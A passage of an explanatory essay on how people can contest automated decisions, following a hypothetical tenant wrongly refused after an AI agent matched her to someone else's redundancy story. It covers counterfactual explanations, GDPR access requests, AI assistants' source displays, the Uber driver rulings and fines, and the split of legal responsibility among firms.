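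Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court or regulator. The coding may also exaggerate the difference, because Stewart classified all the cases alone and counted a borderline case as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access but still lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

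### What a counterfactual explanation is

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time, without having to understand the model. Their method searches for data that are as close as possible to the person's own but lead to a different result. If *x* is the person's data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the desired score, the search looks for the alternative data *x′* that make this sum as small as possible:

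λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large if the alternative's score is far from the target, and the second is large if the alternative differs a lot from the person's real data. The search raises λ, the weight on the first part, until the score is close enough to the target. The distance *d* divides each change by how much that item typically varies between people, so that different kinds of change can be compared, such as an extra €400 of salary and one more month on a lease.

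If the company searched for a score just under its cut-off, it might tell Ana, "With €400 more a month, we would have accepted you."

The method suits a credit model with a fixed list of inputs. The letting company's agent reads whatever it finds, so somebody has to decide which changes to test. The company would probably test a higher salary, but it might never test the possibility that a page is about someone else.

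### Which errors would a counterfactual reveal?

The first kind of error Huang and Grote consider is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, sued after personality tests kept him from getting low-skilled service jobs. A counterfactual showing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have been useful. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and did not matter for the job. A counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough by itself to show discrimination.

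Testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. An applicant might not have got an interview as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but might have got one as a white man. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to test combinations of characteristics as well. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 ways to change one or more of them, even if each has only one alternative.

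In the second kind of error, a model is generally accurate but wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the hospital tells him that he would have been low-risk if he ate meat, he can explain why the usual pattern does not fit him. He can do this only if he knows a fair amount of medicine and the hospital chooses that counterfactual from the many that are true.

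The third kind, which includes Ana's case, is an error in the data, and counterfactuals are bad at revealing it. Aisha, another invented applicant, cannot get a mortgage because the bank has recorded her debts or income wrongly. "With a lower ratio of debt to income, we would have approved you" would alert her if she knew that her ratio was already low enough. But the bank might just as well mention her savings or the size of the loan, and she would learn nothing about the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable.

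### An error nearby

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, states these doubts mathematically. Among people with the same data *x*, a share *p(x)* would repay a loan. A lender wants to approve people whose *p(x)* is above a cut-off, but it does not know *p(x)*, so it relies on a model's estimate. Its decision is wrong, given the data, if the estimate and *p(x)* fall on different sides of the cut-off.

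The paper's first theorem concerns what a counterfactual can prove. Suppose two nearly identical applicants deserve the same decision, but the model approves one and refuses the other. Because the right decision is the same for both, the model must be wrong about at least one person in that small neighbourhood of similar cases. The mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal.

A slightly adapted version of their example shows why. The cut-off is 0.50, and the model overestimates how likely both applicants are to repay.

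| | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Right decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant may reasonably object that such a small difference should not matter. She is right, but the model's mistake was approving the person at 0.26, so she would still have no loan if the lender corrected it.

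Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a model on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. It refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although asking for more money should hardly make anyone a safer borrower. This shows that the model is faulty, but not that the applicant would have repaid. Faults were also easy to find in this model, because the researchers deliberately let it fit its training data too closely. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

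They reach similar conclusions about two other popular methods, Anchors and LIME. Anchors finds a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision for similar cases. If the rule conflicts with common sense, it can show that some nearby decision is wrong. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. If the formula conflicts with common sense, it shows only that some nearby estimate is off, though every nearby decision may be right. Nearly all models have errors somewhere, so neither finding gives a company much reason to reverse a decision.

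### Evidence that could overturn the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence, each of which appeals to the company's own standards.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are equally accurate overall reach different decisions about the same person. It can result from the many arbitrary choices developers make in training, such as the random numbers they start from. Suppose a company trains ten such models, and six refuse an applicant while four accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least four of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. The applicant could fairly say that her result depended on which model the company happened to choose.

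The theorem behind this assumes that the data about the applicant are correct, so it would not help Ana. If all ten models were given the false information that she had lost her job, all ten might refuse her, and the company could present their agreement as confirmation.

The second kind of evidence, incorrect data, fits Ana's case much better. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to someone with the same name. Their theorem assumes that the model would decide correctly if it had the right data. So if a person can prove that the data were wrong, and the model decides differently with the correct data, the original decision was wrong. The company could reject this argument only by doubting its own model. Ana would have to prove that she is not the woman on the page, perhaps with a letter from her employer, and someone would have to rescore her without the page. In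 the earlier test, removing the page brought her score below the cut-off.

Overruling evidence is information that the system never considered. A student accused of using AI to cheat might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Ana could send the tax office's letter about her refund, or a reference from her last landlord. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information does not cause an ideal predictor to make more mistakes on average. But real systems are not ideal, and Ana is in this position because an agent searched for more information. Her documents would probably help her more if a human reviewed them, because a person can judge how much they matter.

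### Asking for reasons

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks that technical explanations address the wrong question. A borrower might learn, for example, that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. This may help a developer find a fault in the model, but it is of little use to the borrower. Górski compares it to explaining a ruling by describing what happened in the judge's brain. Judges instead have to state the facts, the rules that apply and the argument from these to the decision. Górski wants lenders to do the same, and argues that EU law already requires it if courts read the right to an explanation broadly.

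A Polish court that relies on an expert must still give its own reasons, even though courts seldom depart from experts' conclusions. By the same logic, a lender that buys a score from another firm should not be able to answer a rejected applicant with "the credit agency gave you a low score".

This would help Ana because reasons contain claims she can answer. If the company wrote, "You recently lost your job, so we doubt that you can pay the rent," she would see the mistake. But a company could give reasons that sound acceptable and leave out the ones that mattered. It might mention the irregular deposits and omit the web page, especially if it asked a language model to write the letter. Górski accepts that language models can state falsehoods, and suggests adding fixed rules written by experts. A stronger safeguard would be to check the stated reasons against the agent's trace and rerun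 the assessment without each one in turn.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods on properties such as accuracy about the model, stability and brevity. It then weights the ratings by what each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, the right to an explanation, SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a result among the inputs, scored highest with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors scored 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which produces if-then rules, scored 0.67. The same formula also gives 0.67 for the counterfactual method DiCE. DiCE does well on accuracy but has the lowest possible rating for stability, because it can give the same person different counterfactuals each time it runs.

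The ratings are expert opinions that Sovrano and colleagues drafted with ChatGPT and then revised. Sovrano and colleagues do not treat a high score as proof that a method complies. More importantly for Ana, the ranking measures how well a method describes the model. SHAP could get full marks for accuracy by reporting that the redundancy had raised her score the most, even though the redundancy was someone else's.

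### Conclusions that a person can answer point by point

In computational argumentation, a program stores the reasons for and against a conclusion as separate arguments and works out which ones stand. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver argues that the pedestrian crossed on a red light. The pedestrian's side replies that the pedestrian is a child who does not understand traffic rules. Each argument is a point in a graph, and an arrow runs from each reply to the argument it attacks. In the simplest version, an argument stands if every argument attacking it has been defeated.

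A newer version gives arguments numerical strengths. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, have a language model draft the arguments and estimate their strengths, and then a fixed formula combines them. Suppose the letting company did this for the claim "Ana's income is unstable", with a starting value of 0.50 and these invented strengths:

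| Argument | Effect on the claim | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lost her job (D3) | Supports | 0.75 |
| She had two irregular deposits (D2) | Supports | 0.20 |
| She states a regular salary (D1) | Attacks | 0.40 |

The formula first combines the supporting arguments: 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.80. Support exceeds attack by 0.40, so the claim's score rises 40% of the way from 0.50 to 1. It ends at 0.70, and the company refuses Ana.

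Ana then argues that the woman on the page is someone else. If the company gives this argument a strength of 1, the argument about the lost job falls to 0. That leaves support at 0.20, which is 0.20 less than the attack. The claim therefore moves 20% of the way from 0.50 to 0 and ends at 0.40, so the company accepts her.

*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes how to work backwards from such a graph to the changes that would produce a different result, using a credit application as its example. Ana's result would change if the salary argument alone more than doubled in strength, from 0.40 to above 0.80, or if the argument about the lost job fell below 0.25.

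The formula does not set the strength of Ana's rebuttal. If the company only half believed her and gave the rebuttal 0.50, the claim would end at 0.55 and she would still be refused. A language model could also assign poor strengths for reasons nobody can see. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a related system that ranks arguments by the values they serve. Its result can depend on whether a court puts customer protection above fairness to the bank. Argumentation makes such choices visible, so Ana can dispute a specific one, but she needs someone impartial to settle the dispute.

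Unlike with the other methods, a correction cannot simply be filed and ignored. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes how changing or adding an argument makes the program recompute the whole result. In the system that Dejl and colleagues built, a correction can also apply to later cases. The language model drafts general arguments from policy documents, each with conditions for when it applies, and the program selects those that fit each case. Someone could add the condition that a web page counts only if more than the applicant's name matches. That would protect every later applicant who shares a name with someone else, although a badly chosen condition would affect all of them too.

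Dejl and colleagues tested their system on choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It performed about as well as the alternatives with much less computation, and correcting it on a single case substantially improved its results. Rejected tenants may lack the advantages of doctors contesting a treatment recommendation, who have expertise and usually want the same outcome as the system's owner. The company would also have to build its assessments this way from the start, because an argument graph drawn afterwards for its existing agent would only be another account of reasons the agent might not have used.

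### The case for letting people ask their own questions

The best reply to these criticisms is that the problem is who chooses the counterfactual. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better personality test result, and then with a different race. Letting people choose the questions makes "explanation hacking", in which a company picks the explanation that suits it, much harder. It also lets people use what they know about themselves, such as Yaojun's blood disorder.

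Stewart makes a similar proposal, which would let people test changed inputs before they have to hire a lawyer or sue. A company would not have to disclose how its model works. Stewart argues that software is especially suited to this kind of test. Lawyers can't cross-examine a scoring system as they would a human decision-maker, but anyone with access can run it again with one fact changed.

Even the theorem about nearby errors is less damaging than it seems, because it concerns what would justify reversing a decision. Huang and Grote's definition requires only a good enough reason to look at a case again, which a strange counterfactual may still provide.

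People may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help them, much as a doctor asks a patient with headaches about changes the patient hadn't thought to mention. Case workers would cost money, and companies would have to limit the number of questions, since enough answers can reveal sensitive information or let someone copy the model. With only a few questions, a person could start with the most likely error or spread the questions across different kinds of data.

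Ana's more basic problem is that she does not know the web page is in her file. She could use every question on her salary, savings and deposits without discovering it, so she needs to see the data before she can ask useful questions about them.

### A higher salary or a web address?

Suppose the company offers Ana either the counterfactual that she would have got the flat with €400 more a month, or the address of the page about the redundancy.

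The counterfactual may be true, but it gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. She might look for a better-paid job or a cheaper flat, and the next company whose agent searched for her name could refuse her for the same reason. The counterfactual would expose an error only if the company had recorded her salary wrongly and she already earned the higher amount.

With the address, Ana can open the page and see that it is about somebody else. She can prove this with documents she already has, without knowing any statistics, and ask the company to remove the page and assess her again. The address does not show that the page affected her score, but she can use it to demand that the company test whether the page did. An answer such as "Without this page, we would have accepted you" is also a counterfactual, and far more useful than the one about her salary.

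If the agent had never found the page and the company had refused Ana over the two deposits alone, the address would not help her. Every item in her file would be correct, so she would need the company to explain why it thinks two irregular deposits make someone a risky tenant, and a reviewer willing to read the letter from the tax office.

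## What happens when people ask, look and object?

Ana would normally have to send the letting company an access request to get the address of the redundancy page (D3). Researchers and volunteers have sent hundreds of access requests since the GDPR began to apply. Most produced some data, but the replies often left out inferences.

### Asking for the data

*GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) tested 341 controllers worldwide, nearly all of them among the most popular websites of their kind. The researchers could not get any data from 36% of them. Of the controllers that dealt with the request, 88.6% met the legal deadline, and they took 16.4 days on average. Many sent files that were hard to interpret, with no guide to how they were organised. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, found that some websites still compiled the data by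 hand, which made people wait longer, and that a few sent nothing.

A prompt reply can still be incomplete. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) had two people request their data from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp in 2023. Both had used most of these services for years. None of the seven fully met all the requirements the researchers checked. One of Amazon's replies contained 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page to explain them. Microsoft answered only one of the two people, and its reply left out even the data from when that person registered.

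The researchers also compared these replies with ones from 2018. Amazon's 2023 reply included 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier, some of it from 2012. Amazon apparently had this data in 2018 but didn't hand it over, and someone who asked then would have had no way to know it was missing. Ana would have the same problem if the letting company sent her the form and bank statement but left out the web page.

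Some of the replies did include inferences. LinkedIn's contained details it had inferred, such as gender or date of birth. Amazon's shopping profiles for both people included "female" and "shoes", although one of the two is a man. He could tell that "female" was wrong without knowing where it came from, but a label such as "income unstable" is harder to dispute in this way.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, reports how often replies in an earlier study contained what people wanted:

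| Type of data | People who wanted it | Replies that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived data | 82% | 39% |
| Data from third parties | 81% | 49% |
| Metadata, such as when and how a company collected something | 73% | 4% |

Derived data can include simple totals as well as inferences, so fewer than 39% of replies may have contained a conclusion like "income unstable". Even when companies included these types of data, they often left some out.

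Asking can also make people trust companies less. Bowyer, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-GDPR Interaction*, interviewed ten people who had each made four or five requests. Most had hoped to understand what companies did with their data, or to use the data themselves, and were disappointed. They came away more distrustful and felt no more powerful, although they trusted the more open companies more. Petelka, Oreglia and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practices*, found that the people they studied needed many workarounds to get their data, and that the experience lowered their opinion of data protection policies.

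### What companies told the regulators

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, looked at how companies and public bodies handle requests. For its *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025), 30 authorities contacted 13,893 of these organisations, and 1,185 answered a questionnaire. Twelve authorities rated compliance as high or very high, seven rated it as average, and ten said the answers were too varied or too few to judge.

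These ratings are probably too favourable. In many countries answering was voluntary, and an organisation that ignores access requests may also ignore a questionnaire about them. The authorities also relied largely on organisations' own accounts, though some asked for internal documents. IAPP's *EDPB's 2024 coordinated enforcement offers window into right of access* reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found incomplete replies when it reviewed 11 organisations. Some organisations systematically left out certain kinds of data.

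About 74% of the organisations in the EDPB's survey, including a few large ones, reported receiving ten or fewer access requests in 2023. People may not know about the right, but some organisations also fail to recognise a request when they get one, especially if it does not mention the GDPR. Ana should therefore cite Article 15 in her request, although she does not have to.

The survey also found several practices that could stop Ana from seeing the redundancy page. Some organisations search only their most commonly used databases, or send everyone the same set of data. Some never supply extracts from documents, and one said it does not provide internal communications about the person. Others delete data with a short retention period after the request arrives but before they answer it. If the letting company kept Ana's form in its customer database and the agent's trace in a separate system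 that deleted logs after two weeks, she might get the form but nothing about the search for her name.

The survey has little information about inferences. Its table of the data that organisations hold has rows for contact, payment, identification and sensitive data, but none for conclusions about people.

### What assistants show their users

People can sometimes see what data an AI assistant used without making a formal request. In May 2026, OpenAI added a list of sources to ChatGPT's personalised answers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list can include past chats, saved memories, files, emails from a connected account, and the user's standing instructions. The user can open a source, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark a source as irrelevant.

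OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer. OpenAI also does not say that it tests whether the answer would have been different without a source. The list therefore helps show what data ChatGPT had, but it is weaker evidence of which data changed the answer.

Companies that use ChatGPT at work face a further problem, according to VentureBeat, because ChatGPT's list is separate from any logs they already keep of which documents their systems retrieve. If the two differ, someone has to decide which to trust.

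ChatGPT also has a memory summary, which users can read and correct. The summary can leave out details that are less relevant, that do not suit a summary, or that come from sources ChatGPT does not list individually. Removing something completely takes several steps, because ChatGPT can hold the same information in more than one place. If a user deletes a chat, memories saved from it can remain. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete its source.

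When Google let its assistant Gemini draw on users' email, photos and other Google data in January 2026, it said that Gemini would try to mention or explain what it had used, and that users could ask if it did not. Gemini generates the answer itself, and the answer may be wrong. In 2025, Anthropic gave its assistant Claude a memory summary that users can read and edit. When Claude searches a user's old chats, the search appears as a step in the conversation. This is closer to a trace than Gemini's own explanation, but Claude can also use the summary without a search.

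All these displays are for the user. If an employee of the letting company asked ChatGPT about Ana, the employee might see that the answer drew on an old email about her, but Ana would not. She would not see it even if the employee sent her a link to the conversation, because OpenAI leaves the sources out of shared conversations.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues studied what people do with a fuller display. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, links inferences to source messages. They ran it on the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users in the United States.

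Each participant explored the results for about fifteen minutes, then chose one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The tool then added the inference it rated most sensitive from those left in each category. Each person had 12 inferences to rate, except one who had 11, for a total of 215.

Monteiro and colleagues argue that people need different controls for memory and inference. People mainly need to decide whether the system should keep and use a remembered fact, but with an inference they also have to decide whether it is true and whether their messages justify it.

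The participants were more curious than distressed. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 4.33 for interested, 1.72 for afraid and 1.67 for upset. They considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort with an inference was 4.0 out of 5. One participant compared the tool to a journal. However, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

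This discomfort had two causes. One was misrepresentation, where people did not recognise themselves in what the tool said. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. The tool gave another person somebody else's name. A third had asked about something once, and the tool described it as a habit. The false match in Ana's file is a similar mistake.

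The other cause was a mismatch between an inference and the information people expected the system to have, or what they expected it to do. Participants rated 15 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable, often because the subject was sensitive. They rated 23 as accurate but not useful for the system to have. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work did not think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

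People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Average comfort with these was 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that were not surprising. When an inference was both intrusive and surprising, people objected more to how the system could have made it than to its content.

Participants used the links to source messages to work out whether the tool had misunderstood a message or made something up, and then to decide whether to correct the inference or restrict its use. But nobody used a version without the links, so the study cannot show how much the links helped.

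Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot's own provider, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants felt they had agreed to a bargain with the provider but not with the others.

Ana would probably react less calmly than the participants did. They were familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool and had no consequences for them, such as losing a flat.

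A larger study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, found more mistakes. In it, 465 people in the United States let an app called PRIVA-SEE read their contacts, calendar, location and ten of their photos. The app then showed each person five inferences. Participants rated 49% of these as accurate and another 17% as somewhat accurate, but 18% as extremely inaccurate.

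Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about what could happen if others believed a false inference.

Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the errors that participants described. For example, the app might infer that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. People on low incomes were overrepresented in the study, which may have made this error more common. Another 12% were inferences that were true of someone else. One participant explained, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not."

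### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers who work through the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola could lose their income because of a wrong conclusion. Some made access requests and took the companies to court when the answers were inadequate.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favour of the Uber and Ola drivers in April 2023. The Ola drivers had asked for the "fraud probability score" Ola assigned them, their "earning profile", and information about how it allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings* explains that the right to information about the logic of the companies' systems covered fraud detection as well as matching and pricing. The court also held that the companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the systems' decisions, according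 to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The drivers did not get an explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023, Amsterdam's District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain its automated dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union, ADCU.

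Even after a favourable ruling, other drivers may not know what to ask for. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* notes that workers still struggle to learn enough about a platform's data processing to make effective requests, which is also Ana's problem.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of Uber drivers in France, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch data protection authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines from the same complaint: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

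On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a third fine, of €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the software deactivated the account permanently. The authority concluded that no human was involved in these decisions, which broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the violations.

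Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told Sterling (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. It said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts one of the authority's main findings. Gore-Langton (2026) reports a weaker version of this claim in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, that Uber no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone.

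Uber also argued that the case affected few drivers, because it had deactivated only 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and doesn't show how many drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The authority also based the fine on Uber's size. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%.

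The drivers will not receive any of the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request data about the decisions affecting them, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. Those requests led to the investigation, so asking did help the drivers to object. But it took six years and the work of an established human rights organisation and two national authorities. Ana has only her own case, and the letting company will probably have rented the flat to someone else within weeks.

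### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Most people who could appeal against a decision do not. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, where insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF, a US health policy organisation, analysed these decisions for Medicare Advantage, a system of private health plans mainly for older people. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they appealed.

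Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and about 96 of those appeals succeeded, while 883 refusals went unchallenged. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request, so we can't assume that four fifths of the unchallenged refusals were also mistakes. But even if only one in ten of them was wrong, that would be 88 mistakes, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

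People appeal even less often in some other parts of the system. KFF also studied claims for payment, rather than requests for approval, under plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. In 2023, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals therefore succeeded about half as often as in Medicare Advantage, but still often enough to make appealing worthwhile for many people.

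These figures suggest that a company cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its decisions are right. If the letting company's agent wrongly refused 100 applicants because of web pages about other people, the company might hear from only a few of them. The figures do not, however, separate decisions that involved AI from other decisions.

### Do explanations and appeals change anything?

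Experiments have mostly measured whether explanations and appeals make a decision seem fairer. Mireia Yurrita, Tim Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge an automated loan decision. An explanation made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. This raises doubts about laws that rely on human involvement, although oversight could still prevent mistakes.

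In an earlier experiment, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control, than having no appeal at all. Many people used their appeals to dispute the rules themselves or the use of automation, so an appeal that can only check whether the platform applied its rules correctly would not satisfy them. Ana's complaint is easier to resolve, because she only needs the company to accept that she is not the woman on the web page.

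There is less evidence about what people do afterwards. After using PRIVA-SEE, participants in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* were less comfortable letting apps use their data, especially their photos. About 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they would not. The study had no comparison group, and it recorded what people said straight afterwards, when some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It did not check later whether they had changed how they grant permissions.

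*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), by Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert, examined actual behaviour across 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit. When moderators explained why they had removed a post, its author was less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from software worked about as well as those from humans. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so other differences between communities or users may account for part of the effect. The explanations also gave people recourse by teaching them the rules for next time, which would not help Ana.

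## Who has to answer when several companies and agents took part?

Ana's access request goes to the letting company, which may hold only part of the record. The company probably rents its agent from a vendor, whose software calls a language model that another firm runs. Suppose the agent also bought D5, the data broker's report that repeats the redundancy story. Each of these firms could truthfully tell Ana that other firms hold the rest of the record.

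### Controllers, processors, providers and deployers

The GDPR assigns roles according to what each firm does with the data. Firms that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers. A processor uses the data only on a controller's instructions, as a payroll firm does for an employer.

Ana's rights of access, correction and explanation apply against controllers. A processor can refer her to the controller, though its contract must require it to help the controller answer. Joint controllers may agree to divide the work, but under Article 26 Ana can exercise her rights against any of them.

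A joint controller also cannot rely on its partner to comply. On 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million over data about users of the dating app Grindr, according to Europrivacy (2026), which reposts news from European regulators. Xandr had relied on consent that Grindr obtained, but that consent was invalid. The authority held that each joint controller must check the consent for itself.

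The same firm can be a processor for one task and a controller for another. A model developer is a processor while it analyses Ana's file for the letting company, but if it decides to train its next model on that file, it becomes a controller for the training. Navaie therefore suggests assigning roles for each step of an agent's work and recording them in the trace. In Navaie's example of a travel-booking agent, the firm running the agent is the controller for planning and booking, and the payment service is a processor. An outside booking site that reuses the data for its own purposes is a controller for that reuse.

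The AI Act assigns its own roles, which determine who must test, document and supervise a high-risk system. Here the vendor would be the provider and the letting company the deployer, and only the deployer owes an explanation under Article 86. A provider is often a processor under the GDPR, but not when it uses the data for its own purposes. A broker that only sells data has no role under the AI Act. In its annual report, the EDPB (2026) promised to issue joint guidelines with the Commission in 2026 on how the two sets of rules interact.

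### Where Ana's request would stop

| Firm | What it holds | Likely GDPR role | If Ana asks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting company | Her form, bank statement and earlier enquiry, the score and the refusal | Controller | It must answer |
| Agent vendor | The trace, including the search for her name | Processor | It can refer her to the letting company |
| Model developer | For a while, the text the agent sent to the model and the replies | Processor, usually working for the vendor | It can refer her too, except about any training on her data |
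| Data broker | Its report on her, its sources and its customers | Separate controller | It must answer, but she has to know it exists |

The letting company would still have to answer even if its vendor had the trace. The vendor keeps the trace on the company's behalf, so the access request covers it. The request could still fail if the company had since changed vendors. A processor must delete or return the data when its contract ends, as the controller chooses, so the old vendor may have lawfully deleted the trace.

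The letting company should name the broker as a source, and Ana can then ask the broker where it got the story. If the broker bought it from another broker, she has to send a third request and may wait another month. Each firm only has to tell her what it knows about its source, so her search ends at the first firm that did not record where it got the story.

If Ana does reach the original article, she may find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was matching her to the woman it describes. If the broker and the agent each made that match separately, she has two mistakes to correct.

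### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the UK regulator's report on agents, gives an example very close to Ana's, in which a lettings company's agent assesses a potential tenant using incorrect information. Current systems may draw only on sources the company has approved, but a future agent could choose from a vast number of datasets and make further inferences from them. The original error and its effects would then be hard to find and correct.

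The ICO says that agents are not legal entities and that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal information, even if it blames the agent. The letting company therefore could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to search for Ana's name.

The ICO also warns of "invisible processing", where people do not know that an organisation is using their data and so cannot exercise their rights. Organisations that get data from elsewhere must inform the person within a reasonable period. In the EU, Article 14 of the GDPR normally sets a limit of one month and requires the controller to state the source. The letting company should therefore have told Ana about the web page without waiting for her to ask. It might point to a privacy notice that mentions "public sources", but that phrase is too vague to have alerted her and would probably not be enough when the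 company knows the exact page.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published more detailed guidance in February 2026. It was the first European authority to issue such elaborate advice on agents, according to Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) works out each outside service's role from what the agent exchanges with it:

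- If the agent only looks up something impersonal, such as opening hours, and the service cannot link the query to anyone, the service has no role under data protection law.
- If the agent sends personal data to a service for a task such as translation, the service is a processor.
- If the agent fetches personal data from another organisation's register, both organisations are controllers.
- If the company rents the whole agent, the vendor is a processor for the company's data.

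The company must document these data flows and each party's role, and tell people about any additional recipients. It must also choose and configure its agent so that people can exercise their rights over the agent's memory and logs.

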